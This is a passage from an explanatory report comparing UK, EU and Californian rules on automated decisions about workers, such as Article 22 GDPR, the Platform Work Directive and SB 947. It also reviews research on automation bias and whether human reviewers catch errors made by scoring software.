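Parliament put the substance test into the statute. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. These could supply the missing numbers or declare a weak form of review sufficient.

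The larger change is that Britain now generally allows organisations to take significant decisions by software alone, whereas the EU prohibits this with three exceptions. They may rely on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including their own legitimate interests, provided that they tell people about such decisions, let them make representations, and allow them to obtain human intervention and contest the result. Restrictions like the EU's remain mainly for sensitive data.

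A warehouse in Leeds could therefore let the program send the dismissal letters without showing that automation was necessary, as long as its score used no health data or other sensitive information. The law would no longer presume that a person is involved before the decision, but the woman could demand that one look at her case afterwards. British unfair dismissal law would also still apply to a worker with six years' service. The change might make some employers more honest, because those that would otherwise have used a nominal reviewer can now automate openly and accept the safeguards. Workers with less job security bear more of the risk, since they may lose income while they wait for someone to answer.

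### The proposal to recast Article 22

The European Commission proposed its own change to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. The wording appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a working paper from the member state chairing the Council. The Commission would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a rule that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three existing exceptions applies. It would also add to the contract exception that automation can be necessary "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

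The first change is mostly one of tone, since the Court already reads the right as a prohibition and "only where" is still restrictive. The second is more substantive. At present, if a person could decide equally well, that counts against a company's claim that it needed software to decide. Under the proposal, the company could no longer lose on that ground alone. If several automated methods were equally effective, it would have to choose the least intrusive of them.

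Neither change alters the word "solely", so the proposal would do nothing about employers that use a nominal reviewer to avoid the rules on automated decisions. It would help employers that automate openly.

The Commission's reason was legal certainty, which has some merit. Given enough time, a person could in principle take almost any decision about a contract, so under a strict reading of "necessary" the exception would almost never apply. A recruiter with 30,000 applications, for example, could always hire more people to read them. Business groups have defended the package in more general terms. AAVIT, a Czech association that backed a joint industry appeal, wants less duplication and workable rules for companies and researchers. The Commission estimated that the whole package, which covers much more than automated decisions, could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

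European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, fears that the exception would leave the rule with little effect. Its policy officer Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal argued, in an interview for Vorniceanu's *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (2026), that if necessity depends on how a company has designed its service, automation becomes lawful because the business model relies on it. A delivery platform with hardly any managers could then most easily show that automation is necessary. European trade unions attacked the whole package. In ETUC's *Commission must respect EU rule-making rather than bowing to Silicon Valley*, deputy general secretary Isabelle Schömann called it unacceptable to dismantle safeguards for workers in the name of simplification.

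Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec tested the objection for the European Trade Union Institute by applying the proposed amendments to four workplace disputes that had ended in enforcement or in a win for the workers, including the Uber and Ola cases. They concluded that Uber would have been in a stronger position, because it could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary to perform its contracts with drivers even though a person could have made the decision. The drivers might also have had more trouble getting evidence, since the package would give companies broader grounds to refuse requests for personal data.

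That fairly describes the direction of the change, but it doesn't show that Uber would have won. The company would still have had to prove that automation was necessary. It would also have owed the drivers human intervention and a hearing, and nobody had heard them. The restriction on data requests may be the more serious loss, because without the data a driver cannot show that a decision was automated.

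The Council's February 2026 text deleted the Commission's proposed amendment and left Article 22 unchanged. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* welcomed this and urged negotiators to reject any reopening of the article. Cyprus, then chairing the Council, reopened it in May. The Council of the EU's *EU Council Omnibus Third Compromise text May 27 2026* keeps the right not to be subject to automated decisions and restates the safeguards within the new article. This fixes a flaw in the Commission's draft, which left the existing safeguards referring to a paragraph it had removed. But recital 38 of the May text again provides that a company may automate a decision that a person could also have taken.

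A recital is part of a law's preamble. It guides judges without binding them as an article does, so supporters of reform were also unhappy. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised the Council for moving much of the Commission's GDPR reform into recitals and regulators' guidance. The May text is reassuring for workers in one respect, because a new exemption from the duty to inform people about the use of their data would not apply in employment, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

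The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) and the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) summarise data requests, research and breach reporting but don't mention Article 22. The May text therefore remains the clearest guide to the Council's thinking on automated decisions, though it may not match the final wording.

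In June, a joint draft report from Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Parliament as a whole had not adopted a position by late October, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), and negotiations between the institutions cannot conclude until it does. EU leaders had called in March for agreement on simplification before the end of 2026, but this file is now very unlikely to meet that deadline. Until the institutions agree, employers in the EU remain bound by Article 22 as the Court read it in SCHUFA, and can still face the argument that a person could have made the decision.

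## Which decisions about workers must a human take or confirm?

Article 22 of the GDPR no longer applies to a dismissal once a manager has genuinely reviewed it, even if she got it wrong. Newer labour laws instead name the decisions that matter most to a worker's livelihood and require a person to take part in each of them. Some, such as the EU's Platform Work Directive, reserve the decision to a human, so software may recommend a dismissal but only a person can decide on one. Others, such as California's SB 947, let an employer rely on a system's output once a person has corroborated it by checking it against its underlying data or other evidence.

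### Decisions that software may not take

Article 10(5) of *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, consolidated text, 2024) requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a person's contract or account, and any other decision "of equivalent detriment".

The article has no exceptions, so a delivery app that cut off a courier automatically could not rely on the courier's consent or on contractual necessity, as it might under the GDPR. The rule also protects self-employed couriers, because the directive's rules on algorithmic management apply to anyone who works through a platform, with or without an employment contract.

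People will dispute what counts as equivalent detriment. An app that leaves a courier's account open but offers him no deliveries for a month harms him about as much as a suspension would. It is less clear whether refusing to pay for completed work counts. Article 11 obliges platforms to give written reasons for such a refusal, but Article 10(5) doesn't mention it, so a human may have to make the decision only when the sum is large enough to do as much harm as a suspension. Platforms can still let software set prices and allocate jobs. They can probably let it reject applicants too, since an applicant has no contract or account to lose. Article 7, which bans the use of certain data, expressly applies from the start of recruitment, but Article 10 has no such clause.

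The directive doesn't define what a person must do to "take" a decision. Article 10(2) gives some help by requiring platforms to have enough staff to oversee their systems, with the competence, training and authority to do so, including the authority to override the software. Platforms may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat these staff for doing this job. Both the staffing and protection rules go further than the AI Act. But Article 10(2) protects people whose function is "oversight and evaluation", and a platform could argue that a manager who signs off suspensions has a different function. That argument looks weak, because the oversight covers individual decisions that a system supports, and a manager who acts on the system's recommendation is the last person able to check the decision.

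At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how these individual decisions affect workers, including whether workers are treated equally. Workers' representatives take part and receive the results. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed someone's rights, the platform must prevent such decisions in future by changing the system or, if appropriate, abandoning it. Because evaluations look at past decisions, one might show that an app suspends couriers in one district far more often than in others only after some of them have lost their accounts.

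In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those workers had later cleared themselves of wrongdoing (cited in Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). These figures are self-reported, and some workers who were wrongly suspended may never have appealed. Since so many were later cleared, checking before deactivation would probably have spared some of them the lost income. Few platform workers in the EU can rely on Article 10 yet, because only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the required laws by 1 December 2026.

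### Corroboration under SB 947

SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, applies from 1 July 2027. Under the enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces, an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that "primarily relies" on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for that decision.

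The ban on using a discredited output gives the reviewer's doubts legal force. If the warehouse manager notes that the score ignores the heavy aisle and her boss still dismisses the woman based on the score, that would break the law in California. The company could still dismiss the woman on other grounds, such as a supervisor's written evaluation.

The duty to corroborate depends on the word "primarily", which the legislature left undefined. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* expects litigation over it. One sensible test would be whether the company would have considered dismissing the worker without the score. In the warehouse case it would not have, because the program chose her name. The company could reply that the score only drew attention to her and that the manager then decided on the file. An employer that wins this argument does not have to corroborate the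 score, tell the worker that a system was involved, or describe the data about her, because all three duties have the same trigger. Employers therefore have a reason to put a document other than the score in every dismissal file.

The burden of proof limits this tactic. Once someone has shown that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the output or that it followed the rules. The clause is carelessly drafted. It takes effect after a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", which omits termination and includes deactivation, even though the legislature had removed deactivation from the rest of the bill. Because the end of the same sentence does mention termination, a court will probably shift the burden in dismissal cases too, but an employer could argue otherwise.

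What counts as corroboration is also open to argument. The statute lets the reviewer use either the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as managers' evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews. Because an employer can always choose the data behind the output, TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) goes too far in reporting that the human must supply evidence of their own. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *California’s “No Robo Bosses Act” Is Now Law* (2026), is probably right that the statute requires genuine corroboration and that rubber-stamping would not satisfy it.

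For the woman in the heavy aisle, this choice could decide the case. The manager checks that the pick counts produce the score and approves. This corroborates the output but tells the manager nothing new, because the counts don't include weight. The woman's lawyer would have one good reply, that the statute requires the human to corroborate the *decision*, and accurate pick counts show only that she was slow, not that she deserved to lose her job. But the notice the employer must send her refers to a human who corroborated the *output*, so the text supports both readings.

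SB 947 probably also fails to cover a case that the California Senate's labour committee, in its analysis, gave as an example of what the bill was meant to address. The BBC reported in 2018 that a Mr Diallo's manager had been laid off before renewing Diallo's contract in the company's new computer system. The system ended the contract and locked him out of the building and the network, and he lost three weeks' pay before anyone worked out why. SB 947 covers only systems that use techniques such as machine learning or data analytics, and it excludes identity and access management tools, so a system that cuts off everyone whose contract lapses is probably outside it. The directive's definition depends on the decision, not the technique, so a platform that did the same to a courier would breach Article 10(5).

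SB 947 also bans a few uses even when a human makes the decision. Employers may not use a system to infer a protected characteristic such as race or disability, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it. A union and an employer can opt out of the whole law if their contract does so explicitly and provides protection from algorithmic management. The directive lets member states allow collective agreements that depart from some of its provisions, such as those on safety and consultation, but not from Article 10, which contains the requirement for a human decision.

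### What California cut, and why

SB 947 is Senator Jerry McNerney's second attempt. Newsom vetoed his first, SB 7, in October 2025. LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) gives its final text.

| | SB 7 (vetoed) | SB 947 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who it protects | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Decisions that need a person | Discipline, dismissal and deactivation | Discipline and dismissal |
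| Job applicants | Employer must tell them it uses a system | No rule |
| Notice to workers before use | At least 30 days before a system's first use | None |
| Reviewer's task if the employer relies primarily on the output | Review the output and any other relevant information | Corroborate the decision, with the same data or other evidence |
| Output that the employer cannot corroborate | No rule | Employer may not use it |
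| Customer ratings | Not as the only or main input for decisions about workers | No specific limit |

The cut on hiring did not remove any requirement for human review, because SB 7 would have obliged employers to tell applicants about the software but not to have a person review rejections. On dismissals, SB 947 is stricter in one respect, since SB 7 would have let employers use a score even after a reviewer found it misleading.

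In his veto message, quoted in the committee's analysis, Newsom shared the concern about automated dismissals but called the restrictions overly broad. He objected in particular to limiting customer ratings, which he saw as a useful way to reward good employees. He also wanted to see first how well the state privacy agency's new rules worked, since they would already let employees and contractors learn how automated systems used their data. In a passage quoted in National Law Review, he criticised "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". Employers had made much of the same case. CalChamber's *Request for Veto* (2025), a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and allied organisations, said that the bill regulated even low-risk tools and attached costly penalties to any misstep. After the veto, CalChamber (2025) thanked the governor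 and offered to work on a "thoughtful, targeted approach".

McNerney's new bill dropped the notice before use and the rules on applicants, the parts most relevant to everyday software. It was stricter than SB 7 on dismissals. Under the March 2026 version, employers would have needed a human to conduct an independent investigation even if an output only "assisted" a decision. Workers could have sued for damages, and the bill still covered contractors.

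The legislature then took most of this out. A later analysis by the California Legislature describes a version that required the independent investigation only where the employer relied primarily on the output. The final version required corroboration instead of an investigation. Successive digests of the bill show that the legislature also removed the worker's right to sue and then, in a late amendment, changed "worker" to "employee" and deleted deactivation. An early version of SB 7 had gone further than any of these. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, it would have banned primary reliance for discipline, dismissal and deactivation. Within about a year, the legislature had gone from banning primary reliance to allowing it if someone checks the output.

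### One dismissal under three laws

In another version of the heavy-aisle example, the manager has 20 seconds to decide. The manager reads the woman's name, the score and the recommendation, and clicks "approve". The company dismisses the woman the same day.

The manager's click was probably a token gesture under Article 22, because she looked only at the score. The dismissal would then count as solely automated, and none of the three exceptions is likely to cover it.

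The Platform Work Directive doesn't protect her, because she works for the warehouse directly. If she had found her shifts through an app that organises the work, Article 10(5) would apply, and the platform would point out that a person had clicked to approve the recommendation. Read literally, the rule would be satisfied by that click. But the directive aims to promote human oversight, and if the rule is read with that aim in mind, someone who adopts a recommendation without looking at the case has not taken a decision. The second reading is better, since otherwise a platform could comply by paying one person to approve every recommendation unread, but the national laws are too new for courts to have tested it.

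In California, from July 2027, the manager's click might be enough to show that the company didn't rely solely on the program. The dismissal would still be unlawful, because the company relied primarily on the score and nobody corroborated it.

The results diverge further if the facts change slightly.

| What happens | Article 22 GDPR | Article 10(5), if she works through a platform | SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|
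| Manager approves in 20 seconds on the score alone | Probably unlawful | Unclear | Unlawful |
| Manager opens the pick counts, sees that they match the score, and approves | Unclear, since she checked only some of the relevant data | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| Manager hears about the heavy aisle, concludes that the score is misleading, and uses it to dismiss her anyway | Does not apply, because a person decided | Lawful | Unlawful |
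| Program stops her shifts before any manager sees the case | Unlawful without an exception, if the loss is significant | Unlawful, if it amounts to a suspension | Unlawful, if it counts as discipline |

The second row is the most troubling, because the manager has done some work, the company has a record of it, and the mistake still goes uncorrected. To find the mistake, someone has to ask the team leader. The independent investigation in the March 2026 draft would probably have led to that conversation, but none of the three laws clearly requires it. The third row concerns a manager who knows the decision is wrong, which is probably rarer. In that case, the Californian rule has an advantage over both European rules, although ordinary employment law may also protect the woman in many countries.

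If she had been an applicant rejected because of a score, SB 947 would not apply, and Article 10(5) probably would not either. Article 22 would apply if no person had a real part in the rejection. Colorado's law covers hiring, but the applicant has to request a human review after the decision.

### The objections from employers and unions

The employers' complaint about breadth was strongest against the March draft. Their coalition pointed out that the duty to investigate would have been the same whether the software informed 1% or 99% of a decision. A manager who glanced at an attendance chart before issuing a warning might have needed to conduct a full inquiry. The change to "primarily relies" addresses this, but employers now have to interpret the vague word "primarily".

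Cost is a weaker objection when the decision is a dismissal. If the warehouse program produces forty names a week and the manager spends ten minutes on the phone about each, the checks take under seven hours. That is a modest amount of time to spend avoiding wrongful dismissals, and the company would also have to find and train replacements for the people it dismissed. Local governments had a stronger objection about overlap. The League of California Cities and the state's association of counties argued that their union contracts already provide ways to appeal personnel decisions, and that nobody had shown them examples of public employers misusing such systems. Allowing opt-outs by agreement partly answers this, though they feared that it would force them to bargain over essential hospital systems.

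Delay matters most where a worker may be dangerous. Uber and Lyft told the committee that the bill would put riders and drivers at risk and weaken protections against fraud. If a passenger reports an assault at two in the morning, the platform needs to block that driver at once. A rule that reserves the decision for a human can work if someone is on duty, because a person can suspend the account in a minute and investigate afterwards. A corroboration requirement is harder to meet quickly, since the evidence may take days to collect. This is a good argument for allowing a short provisional suspension, which neither text provides for, but not for letting software make the suspension permanent.

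The companies also pointed to Proposition 22, a Californian ballot measure that guarantees app-based drivers an appeal against deactivation, and to a 2025 law that lets rideshare drivers unionise and bargain over the deactivation procedure. These give drivers some protection, but an appeal starts after the driver has lost access to work, and bargaining will help only once it produces an agreement.

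Unions have the stronger case on which workers the law leaves out. The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored SB 947, supported it mainly with two examples from app-based work. By its account, the app for Amazon Flex drivers, who are independent contractors, penalizes them for delays caused by traffic or a locked gate and can end their work automatically. Nurses who found shifts through an app called ShiftKey had their pay set by an algorithm. The final law helps neither group, since it covers only employees and doesn't regulate pay. The federation also cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, and a fifth of those let it decide without human input. That is far above the 2% of European firms that reported using fully automated systems in a Eurobarometer survey. The surveys asked different people different questions,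 and their results are too far apart for either to settle how common fully automated dismissals are among employees, though the evidence of automated removal is more direct for platform workers.

Lawyers who side with workers also find the law weak for the employees it does cover. National Law Review's *California Now Requires Human Review of AI Firing Decisions* (2026) objects that a dismissed employee cannot sue under it for lost wages, and that the civil penalty is $500 per violation. A large employer might well treat that as a cost of doing business. The federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, nevertheless welcomed the signing as a way to ensure human oversight, and unions are seeking protection elsewhere for the groups the law leaves out. A federal bill, the No Robot Bosses Act, would cover applicants as well as existing workers and would restrict employers from relying "predominantly"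 on automated systems, according to Biometric Update's *US senators target AI, biometric surveillance in the workplace*. "Predominantly" would raise the same arguments as "primarily". The bill would apply to private employers with at least eleven covered workers.

### A wider rule for the EU

In December 2025 the European Parliament voted by 451 to 45, with 153 abstentions, to ask the Commission for EU rules on algorithmic management that apply beyond platforms. Parliament can request a proposal but cannot introduce one, and the Commission may decline if it gives its reasons. The resolution is a political position and does not bind employers (Playtech, *Quality Jobs Act și managerul algoritmic*, 2026).

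The Commission was already working on a Quality Jobs Act and had begun consulting the European employers' federations and unions that month. Twelve union bodies and 22 employers' organisations replied. In a second round, from 20 July to 28 September 2026, the Commission set out possible measures, including rules to make automated decisions transparent, keep them under human supervision and prevent excessive monitoring, according to Infobae's *Bruselas consulta a sindicatos y patronales sobre la futura Ley de Empleo* (2026). The Brussels Times' *Labour exploitation and AI oversight targeted in EU's push* (2026) lists algorithmic management as one of five areas under consultation, alongside workplace safety, subcontracting, the digital and green transitions, and enforcement.

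The Commission had planned to present its proposal for the Act before the end of the year. According to Castania's *In Europa serve un lavoro di qualità*, it was still preparing to do so at the start of December. It is therefore not yet possible to tell which decisions the Act would reserve to humans, or whether it would require corroboration.

Employers have so far fought harder over other parts of the package. Otto's *Pracodawcy ostrzegają przed rewolucją w podwykonawstwie* reports that businesses were most worried about subcontracting, and that Robert Lisicki of the Polish employers' confederation Lewiatan called the Commission's early account of AI and algorithmic management balanced. Unions are more worried, and in Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026), Susanna Salovaara, who runs the Brussels office of two Finnish union confederations, feared that the political climate would water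 down the reforms.

Aloisi and De Stefano, writing in Social Europe, want the Act to include an enforceable right to independent human review and a duty to suspend harmful systems. Article 10(5) does not require independence, so the manager who set the target can also be the human who takes the decision. The easiest course for the Commission would be to extend Article 10(5) unchanged to all employers. The woman in the warehouse would then have a right to a human decision, but her employer could argue that a 20-second click satisfied it.

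## Does human review catch a machine's mistakes?

The warehouse manager could probably comply with SB 947 and still approve the mistaken dismissal of the woman from the heavy aisle. Laws that require a human decision or corroboration assume that a reviewer will usually notice mistakes. Researchers have tested that assumption since at least the 1990s, and their results vary with what the reviewer has to check and how easily she can check it.

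Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should lead a person to doubt it. It causes two kinds of error. The manager makes an error of commission if she approves the dismissal even though the rota on her desk shows the move to the heavy aisle. She makes an error of omission if a worker is obviously struggling and she does nothing because the program sent no alert.

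People also reject good advice from software, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of child welfare decisions, summarises earlier findings that people are more likely to over-rely on software when tasks are complex or time is short, and less likely to when they must answer to others for their decisions.

A reviewer can also accept advice that fits her own opinion and reject advice that conflicts with it. A manager who thinks a worker is lazy might treat a low score as proof, but dismiss the same score as a glitch if she likes the worker. She might override many of the program's recommendations without correcting any of its errors.

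### Two experiments on hiring

The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, ran an experiment in which reviewers mostly resisted the machine. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first paid 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants, who added up sets of four numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained software to predict who would do well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans.

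Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from the fair AI and 477 had advice from the generic one. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed. The researchers told those with AI advice which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic version that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

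The professionals followed the fair and the discriminatory advice equally often, but they didn't follow either very often. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, whichever version they had. The Commission's summaries emphasize different parts of this result. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stressed that they were as likely to follow discriminatory advice as fair advice.

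The advice still had some effect. Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. Those advised by the fair AI no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. Those advised by the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians despite the warning.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, and that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. The evidence that people followed the AI at a low rate is strong, but the evidence that they rejected its advice selectively is weaker, because the professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices by about the same amount in all three groups. People kept their prejudices when they had an AI, but the AI did not increase the effect of those prejudices on their choices. In interviews afterwards, 13 participants tended to put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness,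 and asked for guidance on when to override the AI.

The experiment at the University of Washington found almost the opposite. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (*No Thoughts Just AI*, 2025) recruited 528 people online in the United States to screen CVs for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to pick three of five men for an interview. Two qualified candidates were white and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic, with CVs of matched quality. The fifth man was plainly unqualified, as an attention check. Since participants had to pick three, each valid choice favoured either the white or the non-white pair.

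Participants completed one scenario without AI and three with simulated AI recommendations, which were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on tests of real language models, then reversed it for some participants. Under severe bias, the AI recommended every candidate from one group and none from the other. After the researchers removed failed attention checks and scenarios with a technical error, 1,526 scenarios remained. The table gives the share of choices that favoured white candidates. The participants' figures are estimates from a statistical model.

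| Simulated AI | AI, high-status jobs | Participants, high-status jobs | AI, low-status jobs | Participants, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
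| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Without AI, or with a neutral one, participants showed no significant preference between white and non-white candidates. With a moderately biased AI, they reproduced its bias almost exactly. They departed from it measurably only when the bias was total, and then by 9 to 15 percentage points. A low opinion of the AI gave limited protection. Among participants who called its recommendations poor, severe bias in favour of non-white candidates still reduced the preference for white candidates in high-status jobs by about 45%.

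The researchers also tested a remedy by having some participants take an implicit association test before the screening and others afterwards. Such tests measure how quickly people link groups with ideas, here race with social status, and some companies use them in bias training. Taking the test first shifted choices against the usual stereotypes by about 13%. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was, so the test needs more research before employers could rely on it as a safeguard.

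The experiments' designs explain part of the difference in their results. The European professionals knew whether their AI used gender and nationality, saw its grade for each characteristic and had a financial stake in the result. The Americans earned a flat fee and had no warning about bias. They were also choosing among equally good candidates, so accepting a recommendation was never a mistake in any single case. A recruiter who follows the AI and picks two white men over two equally qualified Black men can defend that choice. The discrimination becomes visible only across many files, so even a careful reviewer cannot catch it by looking at one file at a time.

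### When the reviewer can check the answer

Review worked much better in a legal task where the answer was in the documents. When a creditor sues someone over a debt and gets no response, a court can rule for the creditor by default, but its staff should first check that the creditor's paperwork meets the legal requirements. At the Los Angeles Superior Court, attorneys have about four minutes per case. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built a program that assesses seven requirements, such as whether the debt is too old to sue over, and attaches the passages that support each answer (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026).

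In one study, 66 law students trained for 80 minutes, and some were randomly given the program. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each, which produced 204 case reviews with the program and 204 without. Students with the program were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement, a gain of 5.3 percentage points, and 25.9% faster. They made 62% fewer errors in judging whether the documents supported the balance claimed.

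The students who used the program relied on some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them. They scored higher than both the program alone and the unaided students on six of the seven requirements, although their advantage over the program was small and not statistically significant. Few cases were seriously defective, so the results are better evidence of overall accuracy than of how often reviewers would stop an unjust judgment.

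The program's citations probably explain much of the difference from the hiring experiments. A student who reads that the last payment was on 4 December 2022 can check the cited page in less time than it would take to find the date herself. Her question also has a right answer, whereas a recruiter has no page to check for which of four equally good CVs deserves an interview.

The manager can check the warehouse program's pick counts, but whether they justify a dismissal is a judgement, and the log doesn't show the worker's move to the heavy aisle. Perfect citations of the data might therefore make her more confident in the wrong decision.

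The lack of a right answer also makes poor review hard to prove. To show that automation bias caused a decision, someone has to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this benchmark is unstable wherever fairness is disputed, since the supplier and the employer may define fairness differently. It concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now.

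### Reviewers in real administrations

All three experiments were short, and the reviewers had little at stake. The law students' session lasted four hours, and the American participants earned $8.65 for about 25 minutes. Nobody lost a job or a home because of a reviewer's choice. The American recommendations did not come from a working AI, and the European software predicted how well people add up numbers, a skill few employers hire for. Some of the European professionals doubted the choice of characteristics and the format of the advice. A manager who uses the same program for two years may learn where it goes wrong, or may stop looking for errors. The experiments cannot show which happens, or how she behaves when her own boss is watching.

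Some evidence comes from public administrations. Until 2019, a profiling program in Polish job centres scored unemployed people on 24 pieces of information. Clerks were short of time and afraid of trouble from supervisors, and they rejected its result in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

Many clerks had good reason to doubt the program but almost never acted on that doubt, so that rate should not be read as trust. In the government's evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. The national audit office found that it could lead to discrimination, with single mothers, disabled people and rural residents more likely to be placed in the group that received the least help.

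American judges, by contrast, show little sign of over-relying on scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's (2026) research review in *Man and Machine*. The best evidence comes from a randomised field trial of 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without it. In one state, the recommendations lost influence over time.

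A judge who departs from a score risks much less than a Polish clerk did, because her independence protects her and overriding is an accepted part of her job. Even so, the trial doesn't prove that judges catch the machine's mistakes. Judges agreed with the score in 70% of cases, but these include all the cases they would have decided the same way without it. Error rates didn't change, so judges using the score did no better than judges alone.

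Overrides vary in quality as well as number. In Virginia, judges' departures from sentencing recommendations tended to make sentences longer for Black defendants. According to the review, a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues found that a minority did better than the algorithm. Those judges paid attention to violent charges and aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which predicts little. An employer that only counts overrides could not tell whether they improve decisions.

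### Green's argument against oversight rules

Drawing on the earlier research, Ben Green of the University of Michigan argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that rules requiring human oversight can make bad systems easier to adopt. He was writing about governments but considered much of the analysis valid elsewhere.

Of 41 policy documents from around the world, 20 restricted decisions made by software alone, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human input. Most of the documents allow the use of software that would otherwise seem too risky, as long as a person is involved.

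That bargain makes sense only if the person can correct the software, and Green argues that people can't do this reliably. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it, and explanations can make it worse. Even reviewers who don't simply defer to the software give more weight to whatever it highlights. Judges shown a risk score, for example, think more about risk. The reviewer's task is also odd, because organisations buy software that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to spot its errors.

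Green adds that even if the check fails, the rule still reassures officials and the public. His main example is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling. The court worried that a commercial risk score might be inaccurate and biased, but allowed its use in sentencing because judges kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because, it said, the sentence would have been the same without the score. Green replies that a score is pointless if it cannot change any sentence, and that if it can, all the court's original worries apply.

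The rule also shifts blame onto the people who use the system. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man based on a facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed its users, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green concludes that before using an automated tool, an agency should have to justify it in writing, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and obtain public approval. If an agency would not trust a tool to work alone, adding a human overseer should not change its decision.

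Green's argument depends mostly on the claim that people cannot correct software, and the later evidence makes that claim look too broad. The law students caught most of the program's errors. Green himself mentions child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many mistaken scores. His claim holds up better for decisions like hiring, where the reviewer has little to check the advice against.

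The claim about reassurance rests on cases in which officials cited human oversight in their defence. These cases cannot show that the officials would have rejected the tool without that oversight. Private employers seldom need such an excuse, since in most places they may buy a scoring program anyway. Dropping the duty to review would leave their workers without a human check on the score. Green's argument is therefore strongest against laws that remove other protections when a human reviewer is involved, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. It is weaker against SB 947, which adds a check to a practice that was already legal. Green also judges oversight mainly by accuracy, so the argument does not address the view that a worker facing dismissal is owed a hearing before a person.

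### Better review, joint tests or a ban

One reply to Green is that reviews can be designed better. In experiments, results improved when reviewers had to record a preliminary decision before seeing the software's, and the citations in the Los Angeles study had a similar purpose. Green accepts that such measures help but doubts they can close the gap. EU Policy Lab wants organisations to look beyond the individual reviewer by monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. That would suit the hiring problem, where the bias appears only in the pattern of decisions.

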